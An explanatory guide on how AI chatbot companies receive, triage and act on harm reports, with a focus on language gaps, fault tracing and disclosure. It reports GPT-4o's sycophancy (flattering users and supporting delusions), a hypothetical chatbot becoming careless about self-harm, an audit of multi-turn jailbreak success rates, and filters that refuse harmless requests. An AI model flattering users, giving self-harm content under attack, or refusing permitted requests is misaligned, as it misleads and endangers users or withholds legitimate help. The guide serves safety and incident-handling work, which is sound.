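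Teams also need a way to deal with people who keep sending baseless reports. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to consider the number of baseless notices, their share of the sender's total, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the sender's intention. Both the number and the share matter. A charity that files 1,000 notices, 30 of them baseless, has sent more baseless notices than a troll whose 12 notices are all baseless, but only the troll deserves a suspension. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* warns that clearly unfounded notices may lead to action.

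A team can use a sender's record to rank reports that don't mention danger:

Reliability = (sound reports + 1) / (sound reports + baseless reports + 2)

A new sender starts with a credibility score of 50%. Someone with 19 sound reports and one baseless one scores 91%, and a sender with 20 baseless reports scores about 5%. Reports that staff couldn't reproduce should count as neither sound nor baseless, because otherwise people who find rare faults would slowly lose credibility. Even a suspended sender's claim that someone is in danger needs a quick look.

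Most of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea of prioritizing some people's flags, and several would have chosen celebrities and politicians because of their large audiences. But fame is weak evidence that someone flags accurately, and a celebrity's followers may be the people carrying out a mass-flagging campaign. The DSA instead requires trusted flaggers to show expertise, independence from platforms and accurate work, and they can lose the status if they send poor notices.

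The US rule on intimate images is more open to abuse than the DSA. It has no specific penalty for a false request, and it protects platforms that remove an image in good faith. A platform with two days to decide therefore has a strong reason to remove the image before checking the request. This usually helps victims but may also take down lawful images. A quick appeal for the person who posted the image would limit the damage.

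### Replies for three outcomes

A reply should say what staff did, what they found and what the reporter can do next. If a parent reports a conversation on a child's account, the company should leave the child's words out of the reply, because the parent doesn't own the account. The company should also use the contact method the reporter chose, because someone else may read a shared inbox.

When the company has fixed the problem, it should describe the change and its test without promising that the fault can never return:

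> Thank you for your report of 3 March. A specialist read the conversation that night. Our chatbot should not have given that answer, and we are sorry. The model had become less careful about self-harm in long conversations. We changed it on 20 March, then replayed the conversation 600 times, and the harmful answer did not appear. It could still happen in rare cases. If you see anything like it, you can reply to this message and the same team will read it. If your daughter is in danger now, please call your local emergency number.

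A failure to reproduce the answer is the hardest outcome to explain, because the reporter may think that the company doesn't believe them. The reply should admit that a rare fault could have escaped the test:

> We ran 600 tests of the question you reported, on the version you used, and did not see the answer you described. You may well be right about what you saw, since our tests could miss a fault that appears in fewer than one answer in 200. Earlier messages can also change an answer, so a link to the whole conversation would help us. We have kept your report and will test again if we receive a similar one. You can ask for a second reviewer by replying to this message.

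When the company declines to act, it should name the rule it applied and offer a review by someone new. This example concerns a complaint that a chatbot had explained the case for legalising cannabis:

> A reviewer read the answer you reported. The answer set out arguments for and against legalisation and gave no help with breaking the law. Our rules allow this, so we will not change it. If you think we have misread the answer, you can tell us why within six months. Someone who had no part in this decision will review it and send you their reasons. You can also complain to the authority named below.

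## Languages and regions that reports miss

The sample replies above are all in English. If the parent wrote in Telugu, a southern Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, the report could fail in five places before anybody drafted a reply. The parent may never have heard of the form, or may find it only in English. Software may misread the message, and there may be no reviewer who speaks Telugu. Even a reviewer who understands the message may not know a local crisis line or police contact.

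These losses multiply. The table follows 1,000 people in each of two languages after a chatbot has harmed them. The percentages are invented.

| Step | Language A | Still in | Language B | Still in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the channel exists | 40% | 400 | 15% | 150 |
| Finishes the form | 50% | 200 | 30% | 45 |
| Software reads the report correctly | 95% | 190 | 80% | 36 |
| A reviewer understands it | 95% | 181 | 50% | 18 |
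| Someone can act on it | 90% | 162 | 40% | 7 |

A company that only counts incoming reports sees 200 from A and 45 from B, and misses most of the gap. Fixing a single step doesn't achieve much. Translating B's form well enough to match A's completion rate would raise the number of people helped in B from seven to 12. The most effective single fix, making the channel as well known in B as it is in A, would raise it to 19.

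### What people sent to six Indian tiplines

In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale studied six fact-checking organisations that had formed a consortium called Ekta. Each ran its own WhatsApp tipline while four states and the territory of Puducherry voted, during the worst months of COVID-19 in India. Shahi and Hale started with 950 text messages that fact-checkers had handled between March and May 2021. Cleaning the data and dropping languages with fewer than 100 messages left 580 messages from 451 people.

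| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 271 | 199 | 110 |
| People who sent them | 237 | 173 | 61 |
| About COVID-19 | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| About the election | 13% | 34% | 37% |
| About something else | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| Rated false or partly false | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Rated true | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| No verdict on truth | 64% | 74% | 57% |
| Average days to a published fact-check | 2.15 | 2.98 | 3.2 |

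The states that voted were Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal, according to Meedan's launch announcement for Ekta. Their main languages are Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil and Bengali, and each accounted for fewer than 100 messages. Fact-checkers handled some messages in Bengali and Tamil, but Shahi and Hale call the number in regional languages negligible.

Perhaps few people wrote in those languages, or perhaps few fact-checkers could answer them. The data can't separate the two explanations, because a Tamil message that nobody checked isn't in it. *Factorization of Fact-Checks for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2021) lists one Indian fact-checking website that worked in 13 languages, another that worked only in English, and a third, Factly, that worked in English and Telugu. An organisation like Factly could explain why Telugu is so well represented in the data, even though the election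 was held mostly outside Telugu-speaking areas.

Telugu speakers waited about a day longer than English speakers for a fact-check, but they were more likely to get a verdict. Shahi and Hale remark that most Telugu messages were inconclusive, but the shares for English and Hindi were even larger. The waiting times need some caution because the paper gives an overall average of 2.92 days, while the figures for the three languages imply about 2.6.

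"No verdict" covers messages that fact-checkers marked as out of scope, inconclusive or too vague. Some people asked for the capital of India or wanted to join a news group. The fact-checkers also marked as out of scope a message in Hindi, typed with Latin letters, that said "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious". That label may be reasonable on a tipline for rumours, but a channel for harmful AI outputs should send such a message straight to a person who reads Hindi.

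The Telugu messages came from 61 people, who sent an average of 1.8 each, compared with about 1.1 in the other languages. If a few regular senders had lost interest, Telugu would have dropped out of the study. Twenty people wrote in two languages, so the language of a report doesn't always show which community it comes from. Nobody in the data had messages checked by more than one organisation. A sender who picks a tipline that doesn't work in their language probably won't try another, so the organisations have to pass messages to each other.

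### How tiplines find users

Fact-checkers use WhatsApp to reach rural Indians because it is simple and almost everyone has it, according to Shahi and Hale's summary of earlier research. But people who have the app may never have heard of the tipline. *Fact-checks are for the Top 0.1%* (Seelam, Paul Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) examined the reach of fact-checking in rural India, where many users are new to online information, and its title suggests that the reach is narrow. The Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Rural Fact Checkers for Community Narrative Report* (2025) highlights rural women who are using the internet for the first time, and attributes part of the problem to a lack of fact-checking in regional languages.

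Promotion may increase the number of reports a service receives. Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, compared three fact-checkers' tiplines with a chatbot that the national election court ran and WhatsApp promoted heavily. Over the same 76 days, the three tiplines together received 49,422 submissions, and the bot's fact-checking feature received 223,621.

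The extra submissions were unlike the texts sent to the fact-checkers, which were typically long forwarded messages and averaged 637 characters. Texts to the court's bot averaged 35 characters and looked like web searches. The largest group, with 7,211 messages, was about "ballot security", a phrase the bot offered as an example. The bot also accepted only text for its first three weeks, and voters used it for ordinary election information, so promotion can't fully explain the volume or the short messages.

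Hale and colleagues also found that the number of distinct claims sent to the tiplines grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, with no sign of levelling off. Only 18% of the videos sent to either the tiplines or the court's bot appeared in both. A channel that few speakers of a language know about therefore misses problems that nobody else will report, as well as repeat reports of known ones.

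Much of the practical advice comes from Meedan, whose partners advertised their tiplines on Facebook and elsewhere. Meedan recommends putting the phone number in the picture as well as the text, keeping the text under 250 characters, and asking for one specific thing, such as rumours about vaccines. Meedan's *Promoting WhatsApp tiplines* adds that an advert should use the local language and local images, and can target particular cities or age groups. It also recommends that staff check after two days whether conversations have increased, and change the advert if they haven't.

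By November 2020, ten tiplines in India, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria had reached over 600,000 people, according to Meedan. It says adverts supported by Facebook brought in more submissions, but the total doesn't show how many people came only because of the adverts. The pandemic and several elections also pushed numbers up during this period.

News coverage of a launch can also bring people to a reporting channel for a short time. Meedan's *Fighting disinformation in the 2024 Mexican presidential election* describes a chatbot that received 6,940 queries in 54 days. Its busiest days were the launch and election day. People asked about voter identity cards 748 times and about their polling station 616 times, while the most common rumour, that voters' pens were erasable, came up 205 times. A team that advertises a reporting channel should expect many requests for ordinary help and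 have somewhere to send them.

A company could properly measure the effect of promotion at little cost. It could choose 20 regions that share a language, advertise the form in ten chosen at random, and compare valid reports per 100,000 users between the two groups over the next two months.

### Forms and software that expect another language

People who find a reporting channel may still be unable to use it because it doesn't support their language. According to Coda Story, the Checkpoint tipline worked in English, Hindi, Telugu, Bengali and Malayalam, but not Tamil or Marathi. The European Commission's AI complaints tool accepts all official EU languages, but not Arabic or Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak.

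An AI chatbot will talk to a teenager in Tamil even if the company never designed the product for Tamil speakers, but the report button, its categories and the confirmation email may exist only in the languages of the company's website. The company can check this by asking a native speaker of each of the product's 20 most used languages to file a test report in that language. The testers should note whether the text box accepts the script, whether the categories make sense, and which language the reply comes in.

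Software usually has to identify a report's language before anything else can happen. In a set of 950 messages, Shahi and Hale found errors where their software was less than 90% confident of the language. A language expert rechecked those messages, and the researchers corrected 36 by hand. That is a small share, but a mislabeled report may go to a reviewer who can't read it.

Translation adds its own mistakes. Google Translate turned a Latin-script Hindi question about whether there was a lockdown in the state of Maharashtra into "Is Maharashtra Lokhadun?" Someone noticed this error because the result was obvious nonsense. A reviewer could miss an error that turned a suicidal idiom into a remark about tiredness, because the translation would read normally.

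Even a fluent translation can change a reviewer's judgement. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a study in which people judged whether Mandarin posts broke Facebook's rules, using both the originals and English translations. It reports that English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native speakers. A team can test its own process by giving 100 closed cases to a native speaker and to a reviewer who sees only the translation, then comparing their urgency scores.

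### Dialects and mixed scripts

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US digital-rights group, spent 18 months studying content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It interviewed users, language activists, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social-media users. All four are "low-resource" languages, meaning developers have little text for training accurate models, though three of them have tens of millions of speakers.

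*Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages, and says that moderation errors in them are typically high. Each language is difficult in its own way:

- Maghrebi Arabic is a group of spoken North African dialects. People mix in French and often type in Latin letters, using numerals for some Arabic sounds. A model trained on formal Arabic has seen little of this.
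- Kiswahili speakers in Nairobi mix it with English and a fast-changing slang called Sheng.
- Tamil speakers often type in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, and switch to English in mid-sentence.
- Quechua is a family of related varieties, some hard for speakers of others to follow, and many people who speak it rarely write it.

A reviewer listed as an Arabic speaker may not understand every dialect. Someone from Cairo, for example, may misread a message from a teenager in Casablanca without realising it. The company should record which dialects and regions each reviewer knows, and give reviewers an "I don't understand this well enough" button that they can use without it counting against them.

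The system should also send a report to someone who speaks the language if it can't identify that language or can't translate some of the words. Otherwise it might mark the report low priority, and low-priority reports may wait days for any reader.

### How many moderators speak each language

The largest platforms in the EU have to publish the languages their moderators speak. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports from eight social-media platforms.

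Platforms' counts of moderators by language are hard to use. A moderator who speaks three languages can be counted three times. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024. None was assigned to Maltese or Irish, six worked in Estonian, and eight covered Croatian along with Serbian. TikTok said it could cover at least one official language of every member state. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, so six Estonian speakers can keep about one person on duty at a time.

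*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language, using reports from 2023 and 2024. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language. About 16 million EU users of X, eight million of LinkedIn and seven million of Snapchat had no moderators for their national language.

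On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although there was 78 times as much content in Italian. Relative to the amount of content, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators as English, and Arabic and Spanish each had 7%, according to The Media Leader. YouTube had more moderators per video for most EU languages than for English. X's transparency page describes a team with 24-hour coverage and "the ability to cover multiple languages", which would be true even if only a few people covered each language.

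*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, with Twitter's staffing in autumn 2023, moderators could have reviewed about 25% of hateful posts in German and about 1% in Spanish. These figures are rough because they assume that 31% of moderation work went on hate speech in every language, but no plausible error in that share would close the 25-fold gap.

Platforms also had to state in their 2025 reports how accurate their moderation software was in each of the 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, so an outsider can learn little from them about accuracy for Russian speakers in Estonia. Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

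Some overall figures are also easy to misread. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% (rounded) but a recall of 52%, so the software missed nearly half of what it should have caught. Accuracy can be this high despite low recall when almost all posts are harmless, because each harmless post the software correctly ignores counts towards accuracy. A regulator comparing languages should ask for recall and the number of test items used to measure it.

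These are all social-media companies with thousands of moderators. A chatbot company with dozens of safety reviewers can't cover 24 languages with its own staff, so it has to decide which languages to leave to translation or outside help.

### When nobody local can act

Even when a reviewer understands a report, someone must be able to act on it. *A feast for trolls* (2021) compares the removal of toxic posts reported by users of a monitoring tool, about 125 in German and 250 in Hungarian. Platforms removed 50% of the German posts and 10% of the Hungarian ones. The researchers suggest this was probably because German law at the time required quick action on reported content. The Hungarian posts may also have been milder, and the samples are small.

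Profit, as well as law, affects how much moderation a region gets. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* argues that social-media companies provide too few moderators and invest too little in software for markets they consider unprofitable, particularly in Africa. A product can cause serious harm in a country where it earns little, so a company's spending on review shouldn't be based on revenue alone.

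In the parent's case, the company needs a crisis line with Telugu speakers, the right emergency number and someone who knows which child-protection body covers the district. It can collect these details before any report comes in, for every country where the product is available. Somebody has to call each number twice a year to check it, because giving someone a crisis number that doesn't work is worse than giving them none.

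### Whether chatbots are less safe in some languages

Few reports in a language could also mean that the chatbot does less harm in that language. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in English and French. An automated attacker tried over several turns to get each system to produce harmful content, such as material encouraging a child to self-harm. About 35% of the 420 attempts succeeded.

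For three models, tested through the interface that developers use, the success rates were:

| Model | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3-chat) | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 3% |

Each percentage seems to be based on about 30 attempts. Chance could easily produce ChatGPT's difference, but would rarely produce one as large as Gemini's. Gemini was safer in French, so a team shouldn't assume that English is always the safest language. The company mattered more than the language. In English, the most and least resistant models differed by 77 points.

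French and English both have abundant training data, so the audit can't show how the same models behave in Tamil or Quechua. It also measures resistance to deliberate attacks, whereas the parent's daughter may have been asking for help. A company has to run its own tests in each language, using questions that its speakers ask.

### Measuring a gap in reporting

Suppose a chatbot has a million users in each of two languages. In a month, speakers of the first send 400 reports and speakers of the second send 20. Testers run the same number of prompts in each language, and the chatbot gives harmful answers twice as often in the second.

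Reporting rate = reports ÷ (users × conversations per user × share of conversations with a harmful answer)

Suppose each user has ten conversations a month and one in 1,000 goes wrong in the first language. There are then 10,000 harmful conversations in that language, and people report 4% of them. In the second language there are 20,000, and people report 0.1%, which is one-fortieth of the first rate. The ratio would be the same with other figures for conversations per user and harm rate, as long as both languages have the same number of conversations and the harm rate is twice as high in the second.

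The calculation makes several assumptions:

- People use the chatbot equally often in both languages.
- The test prompts resemble what people ask in each language. Native speakers should write them, because translated English questions may miss local problems.
- Graders are equally strict in both languages.
- The same share of reports is valid.
- The company counts each report under the language of the conversation, whatever language the reporter used on the form.
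- The reports and the tests cover the same model version and the same kinds of harm.

Some of these will be wrong, and a manager should see how much that matters.

| What is really true | Gap in reporting rates |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 40 times |
| People hold half as many conversations in the second language | 20 times |
| Half of the first language's reports are baseless, and none of the second's | 20 times |
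| Both of the above | 10 times |
| 30 of the 400 reports concern conversations in the second language | 15 times |

The last row shows why the product should record the language of the conversation. Bilingual people may well choose the English form because they expect a faster answer, and if 30 of them did, the result would change from 40 to 15.

The test also has to be large. If testers run 1,000 prompts in each language and find 10 harmful answers in one and 20 in the other, the true ratio could plausibly be from about one to four, and the reporting gap from 19-fold to 85-fold. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, the gap could plausibly be from 31-fold to 51-fold. The 20 reports are uncertain too, since a long-run average of 12 to 31 a month could plausibly produce that number. But even if the chatbot were equally safe in both languages, a 20-fold reporting gap would remain unexplained.

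If the company then translates the form and advertises it, reports in the second language might rise from 20 to 100 a month. This increase would come from a rise in the reporting rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, still an eighth of the rate in the first language. An executive who looks only at the count would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become five times as dangerous.

### Local organisations as go-betweens

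Someone who won't fill in a foreign company's form may talk to a local reporter or a women's group. Meedan's *The case for collaborations of fact-checkers and grassroots newsrooms* describes how fact-checkers at The Quint, an Indian news site, worked with local newsrooms and media groups in Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Bihar and Assam. The partners collected rumours over WhatsApp and sent back videos and picture cards in languages such as Hindi, Bhojpuri and Assamese. A character called Janaki, who runs a tea stall in Delhi, presented many of the answers.

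The partners heard concerns that a newsroom in Delhi might have missed. In Assam, where the government was compiling a register of citizens, some people avoided COVID-19 treatment because they feared ending up in a detention centre. A fact-check about the treatment wouldn't have addressed that fear. However, the project doesn't show how many people changed their minds, and its staff could work only where they had partners.

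The same approach can help in rich countries. For the 2024 US election, Meedan supported a coalition of newsrooms that focused especially on immigrant communities and languages other than English.

Under EU law, a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator can grant an organisation the status of trusted flagger. Platforms throughout the EU must then prioritise the organisation's notices about illegal content in its field of expertise. The European Commission publishes a list of trusted flaggers, so a company or regulator can see which countries and languages have no flagger in a given field.

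Trujillo and colleagues counted the actions that eight platforms took after trusted flaggers' notices in the second half of 2025. The platforms publish these numbers in their reports and send a record of each action to a public EU database, so the two counts should match.

| Platform | Own report | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,116 | 809 |
| X | 922 | None |
| Instagram | 476 | 208 |
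| Snapchat | 407 | 390 |
| Pinterest | 362 | None |
| TikTok | 120 | 163 |
| YouTube | 84 | 1 |
| LinkedIn | None | None |

By the platforms' count, trusted flaggers prompted about 3,500 actions in six months, or 19 a day across the EU, while notices from everyone else prompted about 1.15 million. The small number doesn't prove failure, because one expert notice may expose a network of abusers, and the table omits notices that platforms rejected. But 19 actions a day are too few for broad coverage of eight platforms and 24 official languages. Because the table's columns disagree, nobody outside the platforms can say how well the system works.

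Lack of funding is one likely reason for the low numbers. Trusted flagger status brings priority but no money, and Trujillo and colleagues cite a 2026 study of trusted flaggers titled "There is literally zero funding". A charity that works in a language with few speakers may not be able to spare anyone to write notices.

The status also fits chatbots poorly because the DSA may not cover harmful advice in a private chat. An AI company that wants this kind of help will have to arrange it itself.

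For social media, Meta runs a Trusted Partner programme that lets selected local organisations, many of them in countries without a law like the DSA, warn the company about dangerous posts and accounts. Internews, a non-profit that supports local media, reported in 2023 that partners often waited a long time for replies. Slow replies do more damage in such a programme than with an ordinary reporting form, because the people who brought the problem to a local group know its staff and will blame them when nothing happens.

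An AI company could avoid some of this with a written agreement. The company should pay the organisation for its time, name a contact with authority to escalate, promise a reply within an hour when someone is in danger and within three working days otherwise, and let the organisation publish how often the company missed those deadlines. A local group may be close to one party or religion, or unwilling to handle reports from people it disapproves of, so the company also has to keep the direct form open.

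### Comparing the options on cost and error

A company can also use machine translation, accept voice messages or hire reviewers. These options fail in different ways, so most teams will need more than one.

| Option | Cost | Typical error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Almost nothing per report | Misses slang, dialect and mixed scripts, sometimes without any sign | A first look at every report |
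| Voice messages | Little to accept, more to review | Poor transcripts of dialect; a voice can identify the speaker | People who speak a language but rarely write it |
| Hired reviewers | High and fixed | Unfamiliar dialects; nobody to check a lone reviewer's judgement | Languages with a steady flow of reports |
| Local organisations | Regular payments and training | Miss people outside their network; may pass reports on late | Finding reporters, explaining context, following up |

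Voice messages may matter most in languages such as Quechua, but people won't necessarily use them much when they are offered. On the three Brazilian tiplines that Hale and colleagues studied, about 3% of submissions (1,379 of 49,422) were audio, and some of those were probably forwarded clips rather than descriptions of a problem. Brazilians mostly share one written language, so the figure could be much higher elsewhere.

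Volunteer reviewers are another possibility. X's Community Notes, for example, publishes a correction only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which uses Greek as its test case, warns that a small language may have too few raters even if they represent a fair range of opinion. Crowd review won't work for most chatbot reports anyway, because the conversations are private.

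Reviewers receive 20 reports a month in the example's second language. A fluent reviewer who spent six minutes on each could read them all carefully in two hours. Reading each report soon after it arrives would require a speaker on duty at all hours, which would take five employees for two hours of work a month. Doing that for ten such languages would take 50 people.

An on-call rota of three or four speakers is a better fit. The company could pay each speaker a small retainer plus a fee per case, and share the rota with other companies or a hotline. Software would translate each report on arrival and automatically phone the on-call speaker if it detects danger or can't interpret the text. The speaker would read all other reports within a day to catch emergencies missed because of translation errors.

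The parent who writes in Telugu at eleven at night would then immediately get a message written in advance by a native speaker, with a crisis line number and a question about whether the girl is safe. If the answer is no, or is too garbled to translate, someone who reads Telugu would get a phone call at home.

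## Turning reports into fixes and into evidence

Once somebody has checked that the parent's daughter is safe, engineers have to stop the chatbot from giving the same advice to another teenager. They start by replaying the conversation hundreds of times to reproduce the fault and count the harmful answers. Software can grade most of the answers while a person checks a sample.

The replay has to include whatever the product had stored about the girl. Auditors usually test systems that have no memory of the user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that such tests can miss harms that develop as a chatbot adapts to one person. If the product had noted that the girl was a novelist, a replay without that note would not reproduce the conditions of her conversation.

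### Finding the faulty layer

Several layers shape an answer. The model writes it, following a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see). A filter may then screen the answer, and the product around the model decides what it remembers and how long a conversation can run. Engineers can look for the fault by changing one thing at a time, as in this invented example:

| What engineers change | Harmful answers in 600 runs |
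|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Delete the stored note about the user | 11 |
| Remove the system prompt | 13 |
| Go back to the previous model | 1 |
| Cut the first 40 turns | 0 |

Chance easily explains the differences between 11, 12 and 13. A drop to about three would be hard to explain by chance, and the count falls that far with the older model and with the shorter conversation. The new model therefore seems to have become less careful late in conversations, though something the girl wrote in the first 40 turns could also be responsible. Replacing those turns with 40 harmless ones would show which explanation is right. The filter also needs work, because it let all 12 answers through.

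Anthropic had to do this kind of detective work in spring 2026, after users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, its programming tool. These were complaints about quality rather than safety, but the search was much the same. The company quickly confirmed that its programming interface was unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, so the cause had to be in the products built on top of the model. It turned out to be three separate changes, which LeadDev dates:

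- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make it faster.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of replies.

Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and people described very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A team that grouped these reports only by symptom would have struggled to find any of the causes.

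Reports of a real fault can also look like ordinary complaints at first. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in August 2025 the company couldn't distinguish early complaints about Claude from normal variation in feedback. It investigated only when the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and then found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model.

### Quick blocks, lasting changes and side effects

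Engineers often need two remedies, one to reduce the harm tonight and another to correct the cause.

| Layer | Quick block | Lasting change | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Return to the previous version | Retrain on better answers | Worse answers on other subjects |
| System prompt | Add or remove an instruction | Rewrite and retest the whole prompt | Curt or overcautious replies |
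| Filter | Make it stricter | Retrain it on the answers it missed | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Product | Switch off a feature or shorten conversations | Redesign what the product remembers | Users lose things they rely on |

A stricter filter is quick to install but can block many harmless answers. Suppose a million people have conversations like the girl's, and 2% of them get a harmful answer. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would stop 18,000 harmful answers and 49,000 harmless ones, some of them meant for people in distress. The company may accept that for a week while engineers retrain the model, but it shouldn't leave the filter like that for a year.

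Small changes to a system prompt need testing as well. In April, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the instruction after four days. Every change to a system prompt now has to pass broad tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

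After the repair, the case goes into a regression test, which engineers rerun before each release to check that the fault hasn't returned. The test should include paraphrases and translations of the original conversation, because a model can learn to handle one wording and still fail on another. It should also include harmless conversations that resemble the dangerous one, such as a teenager asking how to help a friend who self-harms, because a repair that stops the harmful answers has still failed if the chatbot now refuses these requests.

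Engineers also have to decide how many clean runs are enough. If 600 runs produce no harmful answer, the true rate is probably below 0.5%, but that could still mean 5,000 harmful answers among a million users. Showing that the rate is below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean runs. A company with 1,000 old cases can't run each one 6,000 times before every release, so it should save the long tests for the most dangerous faults.

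### Five days in April 2025

The best-documented case in which users' complaints led a developer to withdraw a model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It encouraged impulsive acts and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), supported outright delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

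| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update, and finished the next day |
| 26–27 April | Watched early use and users' feedback, and concluded that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published an account of the failure and promised new tests |

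OpenAI applied a quick block on Sunday and a fuller remedy on Monday. Its own tests had mostly looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since said it will add one and will hold back a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

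Much of the feedback came through social media rather than a reporting form. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that likes and reposts served to group and rank the complaints, because they showed that many people had the same problem. Sycophancy was well suited to this process because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions over several weeks, but those accounts did not lead to similarly quick action. The parent's report would be even less likely to spread, because few parents would post such a conversation.

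Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, briefly brought GPT-4o back after complaints, and retired it in February 2026. Reddit posts mourning a lost AI companion rose sharply with each removal. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard study that also found that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. A company can soften a planned change by giving advance notice and letting users save old conversations. In an emergency it can't give much notice, but it can tell staff who answer reports to expect distressed users.

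### Warning other developers

A fault reported in one company's chatbot may also exist in another's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards can work on many others. A flaw can also affect a model's suppliers and customers. If an image model readily produces synthetic child sexual abuse material, the companies that supplied its training data should check that data for real abuse images, and companies that build apps on the model should test their own products.

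Software companies deal with shared flaws through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the makers privately, and they agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix. If the flaw affects many companies, a coordinator such as CERT contacts them. Each flaw in CVE, a public list of known flaws, has a number so that people know they are discussing the same problem.

AI developers rarely pass reports to each other, which Longpre and colleagues blame on competition. The FLARE-AI software is designed to work around this. When a report names a model, the software suggests sending it to the model's developer and to relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases, then submits it through their systems or official email addresses. Somebody still has to test whether rival models share the flaw, because the reporter may have used only one.

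Sharing a report more widely warns more companies but also makes a leak more likely. If 30 organisations receive a working attack and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. A sensible compromise is to give every affected company a description of the fault immediately, but the exact prompts only to named security staff who need them. The public can have a fuller account after the repair. Delaying publication until then protects people less when anyone can download the model, since old copies will keep running.

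The parent's case is easier. "The model becomes less careful about self-harm after 50 turns" gives an attacker very little and could help every chatbot developer, so there is a strong argument for sharing it the same day.

Longpre and colleagues warn that storing all unfixed flaws in one place would create an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by keeping no copies of reports by default, but this means it can't detect when 40 people have reported the same problem.

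Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold details of a flaw than it seems. A full technical account might expose a company's system prompt or filter settings. But another developer can test for the flaw with just a sample conversation and the failure rate, and neither reveals much about how the first company built its model. Bommasani and colleagues accept that openness can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, but think AI companies disclose so little now that they could share more with almost no downside. Companies may worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity than about being copied, which would explain why they withhold even harmless details.

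### What many reports can show together

Some problems are visible only across many reports. Doctors might each correct and forget occasional mistakes made by an AI tool that writes up their appointments, until somebody notices that many of the mistakes concern medicines taken on a schedule. In a proposal first posted in 2025, Dai and colleagues call for "aggregated individual reporting" to find such patterns. People report their experiences with one system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain findings lead to action, such as a return to an earlier model.

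Two US government databases show why it matters to analyze reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from looking at its complaints as a group, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is instead used to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a given vaccine, and several side effects were first detected this way.

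*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for testing whether a group of users sends more than its expected share of reports. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users and the administrator chooses a factor of two, the test checks whether teenagers send more than 20% of the reports about a certain harm. The test has to remain reliable while reports are still arriving, because checking an ordinary test every day will eventually produce a false alarm.

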